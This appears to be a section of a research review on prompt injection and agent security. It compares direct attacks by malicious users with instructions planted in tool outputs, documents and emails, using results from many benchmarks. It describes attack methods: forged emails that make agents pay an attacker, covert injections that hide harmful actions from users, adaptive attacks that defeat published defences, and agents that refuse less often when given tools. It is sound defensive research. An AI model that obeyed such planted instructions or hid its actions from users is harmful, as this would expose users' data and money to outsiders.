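Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Same Payload, Different Channel*, came close to this design. They wrote 98 attacks, each containing a malicious instruction and a made-up justification, and tested them on ten open-weight models. They put the same text, byte for byte, either in the user's message or in a tool's description or output. In their first comparison, they gave the model tools only in the indirect condition. In the second, they supplied the same tools in both conditions and counted an attack as successful only if the model made the harmful tool call.

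That one correction changed the sign of the gap for three models. Syed and Yasaei subtract the direct rate from the indirect rate. The table subtracts the other way, so its signs are the opposite of theirs. It shows the five models whose gap was negative in the first comparison. Because of rounding, some gaps differ by 0.1 from the difference between the rates shown.

| Model | Indirect ASR | Direct ASR, no tools | Direct ASR, same tools | Gap, no tools | Gap, same tools |
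|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 41.5 | 16.0 | 83.7 | −25.5 | +42.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 45.6 | 35.0 | 75.9 | −10.5 | +30.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 43.9 | 21.8 | 45.6 | −22.0 | +1.7 |
| GLM 4.6 | 37.1 | 16.4 | 35.4 | −20.7 | −1.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 47.3 | 12.2 | 36.7 | −35.0 | −10.5 |

Qwen3 Next 80B tended to refuse harmful requests when it had no tools but complied with most of them when it did, which is why it had seemed far more vulnerable to planted text than to its user. The other five models had a positive gap in both comparisons. With tools matched, only GPT-OSS 120B had a gap reliably below zero. Access to tools did not cause the harmful behavior by itself, since no model made the malicious call when the attack text was absent.

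This is the best evidence so far that text influences most models more when it is in the user's message. But the models are all open-weight and ran without a system prompt, and each attack was a single exchange. Three quarters of the indirect cases used tool descriptions, which models may treat quite differently from an email. In the 24 cases with text in a tool's output, the gap averaged about +23 points across the ten models.

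Identical wording also makes a test less realistic, because real attackers write for the place where their text will appear. A sentence that sounds natural in a chat message may look bizarre in a calendar entry. A paired test estimates how much the channel matters for a given text, but not how often the best available attack would succeed by each route, which is closer to what DTap and the contests are meant to measure.

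*SEAM* (2026) uses a similar pair outside security. It tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, using a safety warning instead of an attack. In one case the warning is that a woman named Mei is 22 weeks pregnant. The agents took the harmful action 7.2 to 43.8 percentage points more often when the warning appeared only in an email on the screen than when the user quoted it word for word. A user who passes on a warning may also be signalling concern, so position may not explain the whole difference. Still, as in Syed and Yasaei's result, text on the screen influenced the agents less than the same text from the user, which made them more dangerous here because the text was a warning.

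Small differences in how the two conditions are set up can make a paired comparison misleading. In the first two experiments of *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 seemed more likely to adopt a false code when it came from a tool result than when it came as plain text. But only the tool result answered an instruction to retrieve something. In a third experiment, the researchers announced both records as inputs and placed them in the final user turn. Claude then adopted the code from plain text in every trial, but did not adopt the code from the tool result in 3 of 60. The tool result's apparent authority seems to have come from how the messages fitted together.

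An agent sees text planted in a tool's output only if it calls the tool, so a paired test may mix the effect of the text's position with the chance that the agent sees it at all. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), which studies hints rather than attacks, avoids this by prefilling the transcript with a tool call and a result containing the hint. The model continues from there, so P(seen) is 1.

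Within a single channel, the way a conflicting instruction is presented can matter as much as the difference between channels. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) compares several ways of placing such an instruction in a tool's output. On average, models followed the user's instruction 14.8 points more often when the conflicting one simply came after the legitimate content than when it had the most elaborate presentation. Grok 4.20 showed the opposite pattern. It followed the user's instruction 77.2% of the time against the elaborate version and 50.6% against the simple one. A study that used only the simple version could therefore rank the same models differently from one that used only the elaborate version.

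### Which kinds of work the test includes

Chen and colleagues publish DTap's direct and indirect rates for each of its 14 domains but not the gaps. Subtracting one from the other gives these figures for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Google ADK with Gemini 3 Pro, in percentage points:

| Domain | Claude Code | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | +8.9 | −11.5 |
| Customer relations | −23.9 | −14.3 |
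| Customer service | +4.2 | −34.8 |
| Travel | −7.9 | −31.8 |
| Code | +0.6 | −6.3 |
| Browser | +15.5 | −26.9 |
| Research | +19.7 | +29.2 |
| File system | +5.0 | +14.0 |
| Windows | +14.0 | +24.9 |
| macOS | −2.1 | −4.2 |
| Finance | −1.6 | −38.0 |
| Legal | −6.6 | +7.7 |
| Telecom | −26.0 | −30.5 |
| Medical | +23.4 | +13.6 |
| **Mean** | **+1.7** | **−7.8** |
| **Standard error across domains** | **3.9** | **6.1** |

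Claude Code's gap of almost zero is an average of large gaps in both directions. Planted text works much better than direct requests in telecom and customer relations, and much worse in medicine and research. Gemini's gaps range from −38.0 in finance to +29.2 in research. Chance explains little of that range, because with 200 finance tasks per route, it could move the finance gap by about nine points either way. The gaps in smaller domains are less precise, especially in macOS, which has only about 50 tasks per route.

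The standard error in the last row is the standard deviation of the 14 gaps divided by the square root of 14. It measures how much the average gap would vary if someone rebuilt the benchmark from 14 other, similar domains. For Gemini, the 95% interval runs from about −21 to +5, which includes zero. Gemini's gap is negative in 9 of the 14 domains, and a fair coin would land heads at least 9 times in 14 tosses about 21% of the time.

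The reversal is real for this collection of tasks, but it is much less certain that Gemini 3 Pro is generally more vulnerable to planted text than to its own user. Weighting each domain by its number of tasks gives similar gaps of −7.4 points for Gemini and +0.9 for Claude Code. Comparing the two agents domain by domain removes some of the variation they share. On average, Gemini's gap is then 9.4 points below Claude Code's, with a standard error of 5.3, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

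A benchmark with fewer domains could have led to very different conclusions. In the research, file-system and Windows domains, direct attacks succeeded more often against all eight DTap agents, including Gemini. In the browser domain, indirect attacks succeeded more often against six of the eight, so a team that tested only browsers would have reported the reversed gap as normal.

The mix of attack channels affects the gap in the same way. Across DTap's attack tasks, the success rate against Gemini 3 Pro was 48.2% for attacks through the prompt alone, 26.7% for text planted only in the environment, 63.4% for tool descriptions and 83.3% for skills. These figures pool tasks with malicious and innocent users, so the differences between them are not exact gaps. But they suggest that Gemini's negative gap comes from tools and skills, and that a benchmark using only emails and web pages might have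 found a positive one.

### Attempts, sessions and persistence

In the 2025 contest, 3.4% of attempts succeeded but 12.7% of sessions did. Together with the totals in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, these rates imply roughly 490,000 sessions with three or four attempts in each. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, a session of k attempts would succeed with this probability:

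**P(session succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

With p at 3.4% and k at 3.7, the formula gives 12%, close to the published figure.

It also shows how persistence alone could produce a gap between routes. Suppose each attempt succeeds 3% of the time by either route, but participants make two attempts in a direct session and ten in an indirect one. The session success rates would be 5.9% and 26.3%, close to the contest's actual rates of 5.7% and 27.1%. The contest's gap could still reflect a real difference between routes, because the organisers did not publish attempts by route and participants may well have tried harder in the direct scenarios, where they could keep arguing with the agent. In that case, the ratio of indirect to direct success would be even higher per attempt than in the published rates.

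Reporting the best of many tries can also widen or close the gap for the same agent. If 6% of direct attempts and 27% of indirect ones succeed against an agent, the gap is −21 points for a single try. For the best of ten independent tries, the rates are 46% and 96%, and the gap is −50 points. For the best of 100, both rates are almost 100% and the gap almost disappears. When the contest organisers replayed selected attacks, a single try broke the models' rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, which leaves room for further tries to widen a gap and then close it.

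Real attackers also learn from their failures. To separate learning from repetition, Jain and colleagues gave their attacking models 15 attempts at each target, with or without a record of earlier attempts and replies. The attackers with the record won 13 of 36 contests, and those without it won none. In the main experiment, success rates against the three target models rose from 0% to 1% when scoring only the first round to 7.9% to 16.8% when scoring all 15, and were still rising at the end. The tests involved only text output and no working tools, so the figures don't translate directly to agents that send money or delete files.

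Tests of defences show most clearly how much a fixed set of attacks can understate the danger. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two defences that reinforce the user's task in the prompt let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the text an agent reads, but over 95% of the adapted ones. Defences against harmful requests from users did no better, and every adapted attack succeeded against one of them, Circuit Breakers.

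Newer work shows many degrees of effort between a fixed template and a determined opponent. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, trained a small language model to write planted text, allowing it up to 260 queries for each case in AgentDojo. The model's success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash was 58.0%, compared with 23.6% for the best fixed template. Against GPT-5-nano, the rate rose from 1.6% to 11.5%. Part of the improvement comes from having up to 260 chances instead of one.

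Researchers have tested Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist planted text, on AgentDojo with attacks of all three strengths. Fixed attacks succeeded about 2% of the time. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr's method reached 21.9%, and Nasr and colleagues reached 96% with a search that could observe more of the model's output. Comparing any one of these indirect rates with a direct rate from another test could produce almost any gap.

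Measuring the gap fairly requires equally strong attackers on both routes, but equal strength is hard to define. Automated attackers can miss attacks that people find. On a selected group of defences, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded in 69% of scenarios, while human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. If people are better than programs at disguising a request but not at placing text in a document, replacing one kind of attacker with the other would change the gap.

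Giving both attackers equal strength may not be realistic either. A malicious user sees every refusal, but an outsider who emails a company usually doesn't see what its agent did, unless the attack sends something back to him or he can practise on a copy of the agent. In a contest, participants quickly learn whether their planted text has worked. Tests that give both attackers the same feedback may therefore overstate the indirect rate relative to the direct one.

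When a user keeps trying in one conversation, the model can see the earlier failed attempts. Jain and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time when each attempt opened a new session and 31.5% when the target had memory of earlier attempts. A direct test that keeps the attacker in one conversation will give a lower success rate than one that allows a fresh start.

### What counts as a successful attack

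Chen and colleagues count an attack only if the agent fully achieves the malicious goal. In one task, a forged email thread is meant to make an agent pay the attacker $2,500 through PayPal. The scoring program checks the recipient, the amount and whether the payment has gone through. If the agent sends $2,000, or starts a payment that stays pending, the attack counts as a failure even though the agent obeyed the attacker. This strictness probably lowers the success rate of indirect attacks more than that of direct ones, because DTap's indirect tasks generally take more tool calls and so give the agent more chances to make a mistake. If so, counting partial success would raise the indirect rate more than the direct rate, making the gap smaller or more negative.

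Judging errors can also affect one route more than the other. In Syed and Yasaei's first comparison, a program checked the indirect attacks for a harmful tool call, but a language model judged whether the text-only replies to direct attacks counted as successes. One of the researchers labelled a sample by hand. The judge agreed on all 22 replies the researcher labelled as failures but missed 6 of the 26 labelled as successes. If it missed the same share of successes for DeepSeek V3, that model's direct rate would be about 45.5% instead of 35.0%, nearly matching its indirect rate of 45.6% and removing the gap of −10.5 points. This correction is rough because it rests on 26 cases. The comparison with matched tools avoids the problem by using the same program for both routes.

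Programs that score attacks make mistakes too. Jain and colleagues warn that their output checks can miss a secret that an agent reveals while refusing. When a language model is the judge, an attacker can fool the judge as well as the agent. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand to make sure they had beaten the defence and not just the scoring.

An innocent user can sometimes limit the damage if the agent reports what it has done. *What Did You Do Behind My Back?!* therefore splits the success rate of indirect attacks into covert successes, which leave no trace in the agent's final reply, and overt ones, which the user can detect from it. The outcome depends mostly on what the agent does after the harmful action, since it tends to report the action if it stops there but to describe only the user's task if it returns to that task. Adding one sentence that steered the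 agent back to the user's task raised the covert rate on Qwen3-235B to 33.7%, 3.3 percentage points above the strongest earlier attack.

This distinction has no real counterpart in a direct attack by a malicious user, who already knows what he asked for. The victims are other people, and they don't see the reply. Anyone who decides that only covert indirect attacks should count therefore lowers the indirect rate and leaves the direct rate alone:

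**Gap counting only covert indirect attacks = original gap + overt indirect ASR**

Excluding attacks that the agent openly reports could reverse a small negative gap. GPT-4o's gap of −2.1 points in the 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues would turn positive if the agent reported using the attacker's tool in 3% of all attacked tasks. Whether such attacks should count depends on the harm. A user who reads that the agent deleted a calendar entry can restore it, but can't undo the leak if the agent emailed the customer list to a stranger.

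## Seeing the planted text and being able to act on it

An indirect attack can fail without the agent resisting it, if the agent never reaches the planted text or tries to follow it and makes a mistake. Tests count both cases as failed attacks, just as if the model had recognized the attack. Since an agent always reads its user's message, a less capable agent can appear safe against indirect attacks and still carry out many harmful requests from its user.

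### Whether the agent gets as far as the text

Wang and colleagues used StakeBench to test how exposure to a planted instruction affects the success of attacks that try to make a shopping agent buy the attacker's product. They ran BrowserUse from four starting points: the shop's home page, the search results, the product page and the planted instruction. The attacks succeeded in 70.8% of runs that began at the home page and 97.2% of runs that began at the planted instruction.

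If agents that reach the text are equally likely to obey it and finish the purchase in both conditions, the ratio of the two rates is the share of full runs that got that far:

**P(seen) = 70.8 ÷ 97.2 ≈ 73%**

By this estimate, about 27% of the full runs went wrong before the agent saw the attack, and almost every agent that saw it bought the wrong product. Wang and colleagues inspected the runs and also attribute the difference to failures before exposure, not to agents being easier to fool when they start at the planted text.

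The assumption of equal compliance could still be wrong. An agent that has spent many steps on its user's task may stick to it more firmly than one that sees the planted instruction at the start, in which case more than 73% of the full runs must have reached the text. The true share can't be much lower than 73%, since 70.8% of the runs succeeded and an agent would rarely pick the attacker's product by chance. The sample also seems small, since both percentages fit a total of 72 runs per starting point. With so few runs, chance alone could put the estimate anywhere between about 63% and 85%.

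Agents failing to see the planted text could account for a good part of StakeBench's gaps. Suppose BrowserUse agents saw the text in 73% of indirect attacks of every kind, which nobody has measured. If they always saw it, the indirect success rate with GPT-5 would rise from 53.0% to 72.8%, and the gap would shrink from +39.3 points to +19.5. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap would shrink from +23.0 points to +2.9. These corrections are probably too large, because agents can also get lost on the way to the product during direct attacks, and the calculation removes such failures only from the indirect attacks.

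Some agents often get lost. BrowserUse with Gemini 2.5 Flash got stuck in loops, navigated erratically or otherwise malfunctioned in 28.9% of runs under indirect attack and 14.8% under direct attack. With GPT-5, the figures were 4.9% and 3.4%.

The exposure test covers only one agent system and one kind of harm. StakeBench's shoppers also tend to send the agent to the reviews, and some allow it to buy a different product if the reviews recommend one. An agent whose user only asks for a product by name might never read the planted review.

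### Early or late in the task

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, varied the step at which the agent would encounter the planted text. ReAct agents alternate between written reasoning and tool calls. Each of the 20 scenarios had a sequence of three tools, and Rashidi put the text in the output of the first, second or third tool, or in the output of a fourth or fifth call that the task did not require. The model was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The last column below shows successful attacks as a share of the trials in which the agent reached the text.

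| Step with the planted text | Trials that reached it (of 20) | Successful attacks | ASR | Success after reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The success rate drops from the first step to the second almost entirely because the agent reached the planted text in fewer trials. If the agent had obeyed the text in 67% of the trials that reached it at both steps, its success rate at the second would have been 23%, close to the 20% that Rashidi measured. The agent also seems to obey the text less often at later steps, but only a handful of trials support this. The number of trials that reached the text is approximate, because Rashidi inferred it from the number of tool calls the agent made.

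In one scenario, the user asks what meetings he has this week. GPT-4o-mini read the planted text when it was in the calendar and emailed the schedule to the attacker. When the text was in the contact list, the next tool in the sequence, the agent answered from the calendar and never opened the contacts. To summarise a report, however, an agent has to search for the file and then open it, so it can hardly avoid the second step. Attacks at that step succeeded in three of four file scenarios.

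An attacker must therefore plant text where the task forces the agent to read it, whether at the first step or the tenth. This weakens Rashidi's suggestion that cleaning only the first tool result would catch 67% of successful attacks. That figure comes from an equal number of trials at each step, but an attacker who knew about the filter would put the text inside the file. Changing the limit on the agent's turns made almost no difference because most tasks ended within three steps.

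Rashidi ran the same attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5, and none succeeded. But in 9 of the 20 trials with text at the first step, Haiku called no tools. Asked about the week's meetings, it answered as if it already had the calendar. An agent that does this is safe from a poisoned calendar only because it doesn't read it. In the other 11 trials, Haiku called a tool and still did not obey, which is some evidence of real resistance. However, a model that obeyed a fifth of the time would also have about a 9% chance of obeying in none of 11 trials.

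### Early or late in the text

Position also affects whether an agent acts on planted text it has seen. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) put its attacks in the outputs of tools that the user's task required, so an agent doing the task would normally see them. Attacks near the end of the output worked best, with a success rate of up to 70% on GPT-4o.

The same pattern appears in much longer documents. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested models on reviewing papers, screening CVs, approving code changes and summarising email threads, using documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. Planted text succeeded more often in the middle or at the end of a document than at the front, especially in emails and code.

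These results are consistent with Rashidi's. Text that appears late in a task is less likely to reach the model, but once the model has received a document, text near the end seems to influence it more. If the user asks for a summary of a whole email thread, an outsider's message at the end is both likely to reach the model and well placed to influence it.

Long documents may also weaken defences. The same kind of attack on the smaller version of Meta-SecAlign, an injection-resistant model, succeeded 0% of the time on AgentDojo and 78% of the time on Liu and colleagues' long documents. The tasks differ in more than length, since a request for a high score fits naturally into a paper review. Liu and colleagues ran a separate test that changed only the amount of harmless text and found that length alone had an effect, though they could not determine why.

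An agent's tools also fill its context window, the amount of text the model can process at once. If a long task overflows the window, the planted text may drop out along with everything else, and the attack will fail because the model can't work properly.

### GPT-OSS-120B: a weak agent that complies with its user

DTap provides the clearest example of an agent that may be less vulnerable to indirect attacks because it is less capable. GPT-OSS-120B completed 36.2% of ordinary tasks, less than half the rate of the next-weakest agent. Indirect attacks on it succeeded 28.5% of the time, the third-lowest rate among the eight agents. A company that tested it only with planted text might conclude that it was fairly safe, even though direct attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time.

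The legal domain comes closest to showing why. Ordinary legal tasks often take ten or more tool calls, with 37 legal tools to choose from, and GPT-OSS-120B completed only 9.7% of them. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to its 131,000-token context window. They say the same limit made the model miss injected content, and that planted text therefore worked less well on it than on OpenAI's GPT-5 models, even though GPT-OSS-120B has weaker safety training.

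A comparison with GPT-5.4, which ran in the same framework and faced the same attacks, supports this explanation. In the legal domain, direct attacks succeeded slightly more often against GPT-OSS-120B than against GPT-5.4, but indirect attacks succeeded only about half as often against GPT-OSS-120B as against GPT-5.4. A count of the runs in which the planted text never reached the model would make the explanation firmer. The table gives both models' attack success rates, in percentages, for six of DTap's 14 domains.

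| Domain | Ordinary tasks, GPT-OSS | Ordinary tasks, GPT-5.4 | Direct ASR, GPT-OSS | Direct ASR, GPT-5.4 | Indirect ASR, GPT-OSS | Indirect ASR, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 9.7 | 90.5 | 60.5 | 54.0 | 30.9 | 58.1 |
| Workflow | 56.8 | 79.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 | 7.2 | 50.8 |
| Code | 49.5 | 98.5 | 60.0 | 62.5 | 15.7 | 62.2 |
| Finance | 12.8 | 96.6 | 37.8 | 30.5 | 33.6 | 35.9 |
| Medical | 35.8 | 86.1 | 61.3 | 60.4 | 62.1 | 37.5 |
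| Telecom | 65.0 | 71.8 | 56.0 | 38.5 | 53.1 | 20.8 |

In workflow and code, as in the legal domain, direct attacks succeeded at similar rates on the two models, but indirect attacks succeeded much less often on GPT-OSS-120B. In medicine and telecom, planted text worked far better on GPT-OSS-120B than on GPT-5.4, although GPT-OSS-120B was worse at the ordinary tasks. In finance, GPT-OSS-120B completed hardly any ordinary tasks, but planted text worked almost as well on it as on GPT-5.4.

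In workflow, this model completed more than half of the ordinary tasks and 61.7% of the direct attacks, so it could clearly use the email and calendar tools. Incompetence alone therefore can't explain even this model's indirect rate of 7.2%. Perhaps it never saw the planted text or did not take it as an instruction, or perhaps the planted attacks needed longer sequences of actions than it could manage.

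Dividing an agent's attack success rate by its success rate on ordinary tasks does not correct for incompetence, because an attack can be much easier than the task around it. For GPT-OSS-120B in medicine, the division gives an impossible 173%. A legal agent may have to search case law, read opinions and draft a memo to pass an ordinary task, but it can leak a client's strategy with one email to the wrong address. To measure the last stage properly, a tester would have to give the agent the attacker's actions as a harmless assignment and see how often it completed them.

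### Are more capable models easier to hijack?

The idea that capable models are easier to hijack goes back at least to 2024, when Debenedetti and colleagues tried one generic attack on ten models. Command R+ solved 25.4% of the ordinary tasks and carried out under 1% of the attacks, while GPT-4o solved 69.0% and carried out 47.7%. Across the ten models, the correlation between the two rates was about 0.73. Claude 3 Opus was the one clear exception, solving 66.6% of the tasks but carrying out only 11.3% of the attacks.

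The explanation in *AgentDojo* is that weak models often fail at the attacker's goal even when the injection works. GPT-4o had this problem too. One attack told it to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal information. It often did one but never both, so the attack's success rate was zero.

*Agent Security Bench* (Zhang et al., 2024) reported that average attack success first rose with a model's general ability, as models got better at following the attacker's instructions. It then fell among the strongest models, which refused more often. *MCP Security Bench* (2025), which tests attacks through a common standard for connecting agents to tools, found that stronger models were more vulnerable and attributed this to their skill at calling tools and following instructions.

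If exposure and competence produce the pattern, it should disappear in a test where the model always receives the text and has almost nothing to do. Liu and colleagues' document tasks come close to this, because the model gets the whole document at once and only has to write a favourable verdict or include a link. Averaged over the four tasks, planted text that impersonated someone in authority succeeded 61% of the time against GPT-5.6, 79% against GPT-4o, 89% against Llama 3.1 8B and 98% against Qwen3.5-9B. The small models were the easiest to hijack. Different companies trained these models in different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate ability, but it suggests that the weak models in *AgentDojo* got good results because they failed at the work.

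Among recent capable agents, task ability is a poor predictor of how often indirect attacks succeed. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5 (in OpenClaw) completed 87.0% and 86.3% of DTap's ordinary tasks, but indirect attacks succeeded 55.7% of the time against Gemini and 17.7% against GPT-5.5. Chen and colleagues describe robustness as mostly uncorrelated with usefulness.

They claim more specifically that, on their macOS tasks, stronger models are more open to direct attacks but about as resistant to indirect ones as weaker models are. Their figures don't support this. In OpenAI's framework, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 had direct rates of 20.0%, 40.4% and 30.4%, and their indirect rates rose and fell with them, at 18.3%, 38.8% and 26.7%. GPT-5.5 completed the most ordinary macOS tasks (91.7%) but had the lowest direct rate (6.3%) and no indirect successes. These figures are rough, with only about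 50 attacks per route, but they don't support a general rule that more capable agents are easier to misuse.

### What greater ability should do to the gap

Suppose a developer made an agent more capable without changing its willingness to obey each kind of instruction. In the stage-by-stage formula, greater ability raises the chance of completion on both routes and the chance of seeing the text on the indirect route. Both success rates should rise, and the indirect rate should rise by a larger factor.

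A hypothetical agent agrees to 60% of its user's harmful requests and to 50% of the planted instructions it sees. A less capable version sees the planted text 60% of the time and completes 45% of the actions it attempts, so direct attacks succeed 27% of the time and indirect attacks 13.5%. A more capable version sees the text 95% of the time and completes 90% of its actions, so direct attacks succeed 54% of the time and indirect attacks about 43%. The indirect rate more than triples, but the gap between direct and indirect attacks shrinks only slightly, from 13.5 points to about 11. If only completion had improved, the gap would have doubled to 27 points.

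Longer attacks gain more when an agent becomes more reliable. If each tool call works 80% of the time, an agent completes 41% of four-call attacks and 17% of eight-call attacks. At 98% per call, it completes 92% and 85%. Since DTap's indirect tasks generally take more calls than its direct ones, a more reliable agent should lose some of its protection against planted text. Wang and colleagues also regard their indirect rates as a lower bound on the threat to more capable agents, but their reason is that a more reliable agent will fail less often before it reaches the planted text.

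That view holds only if the agent's willingness to obey stays the same, and in practice developers change the training along with the ability. When Chen and colleagues tested OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 in place of GPT-5.2, success on ordinary tasks rose from 78.5% to 86.3%. Direct attack success fell by a quarter and indirect attack success by half, which widened the gap from +3.0 points to +11.2. Some of the fall may have occurred because attacks built against GPT-5.1 transferred poorly to a newer model. But there is no obvious reason why an agent that was better at ordinary tasks would see less planted text or fail more often at simple actions, so most of the fall probably came from the stages in between, which determine whether the agent obeys.

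## Recognising a harmful request and refusing it

In a direct attack, the harmful request comes from the user, as when a salesman asks his company's agent to email him the customer list. The model is supposed to do what users ask, and his message looks like any other user's, so only the content of the request can give the model a reason to refuse. Apart from mistakes the agent makes while carrying out the request, refusal is the main thing that stops a direct attack.

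Developers train refusal mostly after a model has learned to predict text. They show it harmful requests paired with refusals, then reward it for refusing requests that break their rules, using ratings from people or other models. They also train it on innocent requests that resemble harmful ones, so that it doesn't refuse, for example, every request that mentions a customer list. Much of this training has traditionally used conversations, where the harm is a piece of text such as instructions for building a weapon, but an agent has to apply the same judgement to actions.

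### Planted goals that are harmless in themselves

An outsider can often attack an agent without asking for anything the model would refuse. Users routinely tell agents to forward files and mark emails as read, and in an attack these actions are harmful only because the user didn't want them. No rule about harmful content would have helped when the fake marketing email in the 2025 contest made an assistant hide a message about a contract deadline. The model would have had to notice that the instruction didn't come from its user, which is a different skill from recognising harm.

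Some benchmarks deliberately use goals that a model is unlikely to refuse as harmful. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing injections, has a language model write the planted tasks, with instructions to avoid harmful ones that a model would reject. An indirect success rate measured on goals like these is almost no evidence of how well a model refuses harmful requests. Comparing it with a direct rate for fraud or weapons requests would not separate the effect of the kind of harm from the effect of the attack route.

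Developers can't simply extend refusal to ordinary actions. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* points out that a model that guards against theft by looking for dangerous uploads has to be suspicious of every upload request, including those from its users.

Refusal can still help when the planted goal itself looks harmful. In the same study, a standard injection telling an agent to upload a file of secrets succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on every model except GPT-OSS-20B (26%). The researchers suspect that models recognise this kind of theft as a familiar attack. If so, a less familiar-looking theft would succeed more often.

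### Refusal weakens when the model has tools

Researchers noticed in 2024 that safety training didn't carry over well from conversations to agents. Andriushchenko and colleagues released AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests that require tools. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes its evaluation set as 176 harmful requests in 11 categories and 176 harmless ones involving similar tasks and tools. Also in 2024, Kumar and colleagues published *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, which found that models refused far less often as agents than in conversation.

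*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) examines when models stop refusing by giving AgentHarm requests to eight open-weight models under several conditions. In one, the model had no tools and answered in prose. In another, it could see the tools needed for the harmful action but was told to reply in prose. In a third, it was told to carry out the action. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused.

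| Model | Conversation | Tools visible, told to reply in prose | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 99.8 | 82.6 | 79.4 |

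Most of these models look about equally safe in conversation, but their refusal rates range from 9.6% to 79.4% once they have tools, so a chat test gives little idea of which model would make the safer agent. A system prompt that encouraged tool use without providing any tools made no consistent difference. Showing the models tools they were told not to use accounted for 35% to 88% of the total drop in refusal rate. Some of the drop may come from the scoring, since a language model judged the conversations while a program checked for harmful tool calls in the other conditions.

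Rodríguez and colleagues could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones by looking at the models' internal activity, so the models were still detecting harm. But at the same level of detected harm, a model was less likely to refuse when it had tools, especially if the request seemed only mildly harmful. Its remaining refusals with tools were also easier to break. The researchers took requests that a model had refused both with and without tools and ran an automated search for text that would change its answer. Within 40 steps, the search broke all of Llama 3.1 70B's refusals with tools and none of its refusals in conversation. For Ministral 3 the difference was small, with 100% broken with tools and 92% in conversation.

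Pan and colleagues also found, on a different set of requests, that Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% in conversation and 3% as an agent. They traced much of the problem to the format of the tool descriptions, which agents usually receive as structured data with nested fields. Rewriting the descriptions as plain text restored most of the model's internal separation between harmful and harmless requests, but replacing the words with nonsense while keeping the format did not. Perhaps training in tool use has taught models to associate the structured format with taking action.

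An intervention on the model's internal activity supports this account. Subtracting the average change that the format produces in that activity raised refusals from 5% to 47.5% and reduced harmful tool calls from 95% to 45%. Doubling the correction made most of the output unusable.

Both teams found that the internal signal of harm is weaker on agent inputs than in conversations but still present, though Pan and colleagues describe it as degraded and Rodríguez and colleagues as preserved. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, a measure of harm fitted to conversations scored 0.927 on Llama 3.1 8B's conversations and 0.740 on its agent inputs in one study, and 0.947 and 0.809 in the other.

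Larger commercial models also have this weakness, to varying degrees. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested open and proprietary models on three benchmarks that combine text and images, and found that the models refused less often when they used tools. One suggested reason is that the original request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate. Repeating the request just before the final answer partly restored the refusal rate.

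How often an agent refuses also depends heavily on the test. In one set of tasks in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 85%, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 every time. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 cited a US computer-crime law and the fact that the web address seemed to belong to a real site. In another of the study's tests, Sonnet 4.5 never refused.

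In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused none of the harmful requests until the researchers made refusal one of the agent's available actions and had it reason about safety separately. Both then refused more than 90%. Without added safeguards, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 84.1% of AgentHarm requests in *Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026) and GPT-OSS-120B refused 95.5%, while some other models refused almost none. These rates may be inaccurate because the study used a crude method to detect refusals, searching for phrases such as "I cannot". GPT-OSS-120B's rate also applies only to requests that openly state their purpose. DTap's disguised direct attacks succeeded against the same model 46.5% of the time.

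### Visible harms and harms that emerge from ordinary steps

Many harmful tasks contain no step that looks harmful. To steal customer data, an agent might look up a record, copy some of it and send an email, all routine steps in legitimate work. Chen and colleagues found that agents were much better at resisting attacks whose harm is visible in the text, such as requests for weapons instructions or sexual content.

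The table gives the percentage of optimised attacks that succeeded in Chen and colleagues' customer-relations domain, where the contrast is clear. "Prohibited content" covers weapons, adult content and political campaigning. The table also includes Claude Opus 4.6, which they ran in this domain but left out of their overall results.

| Agent | Data theft, direct | Prohibited content, direct | Data theft, indirect | Prohibited content, indirect |
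|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 80.0 | 40.0 | 67.5 | 20.0 |
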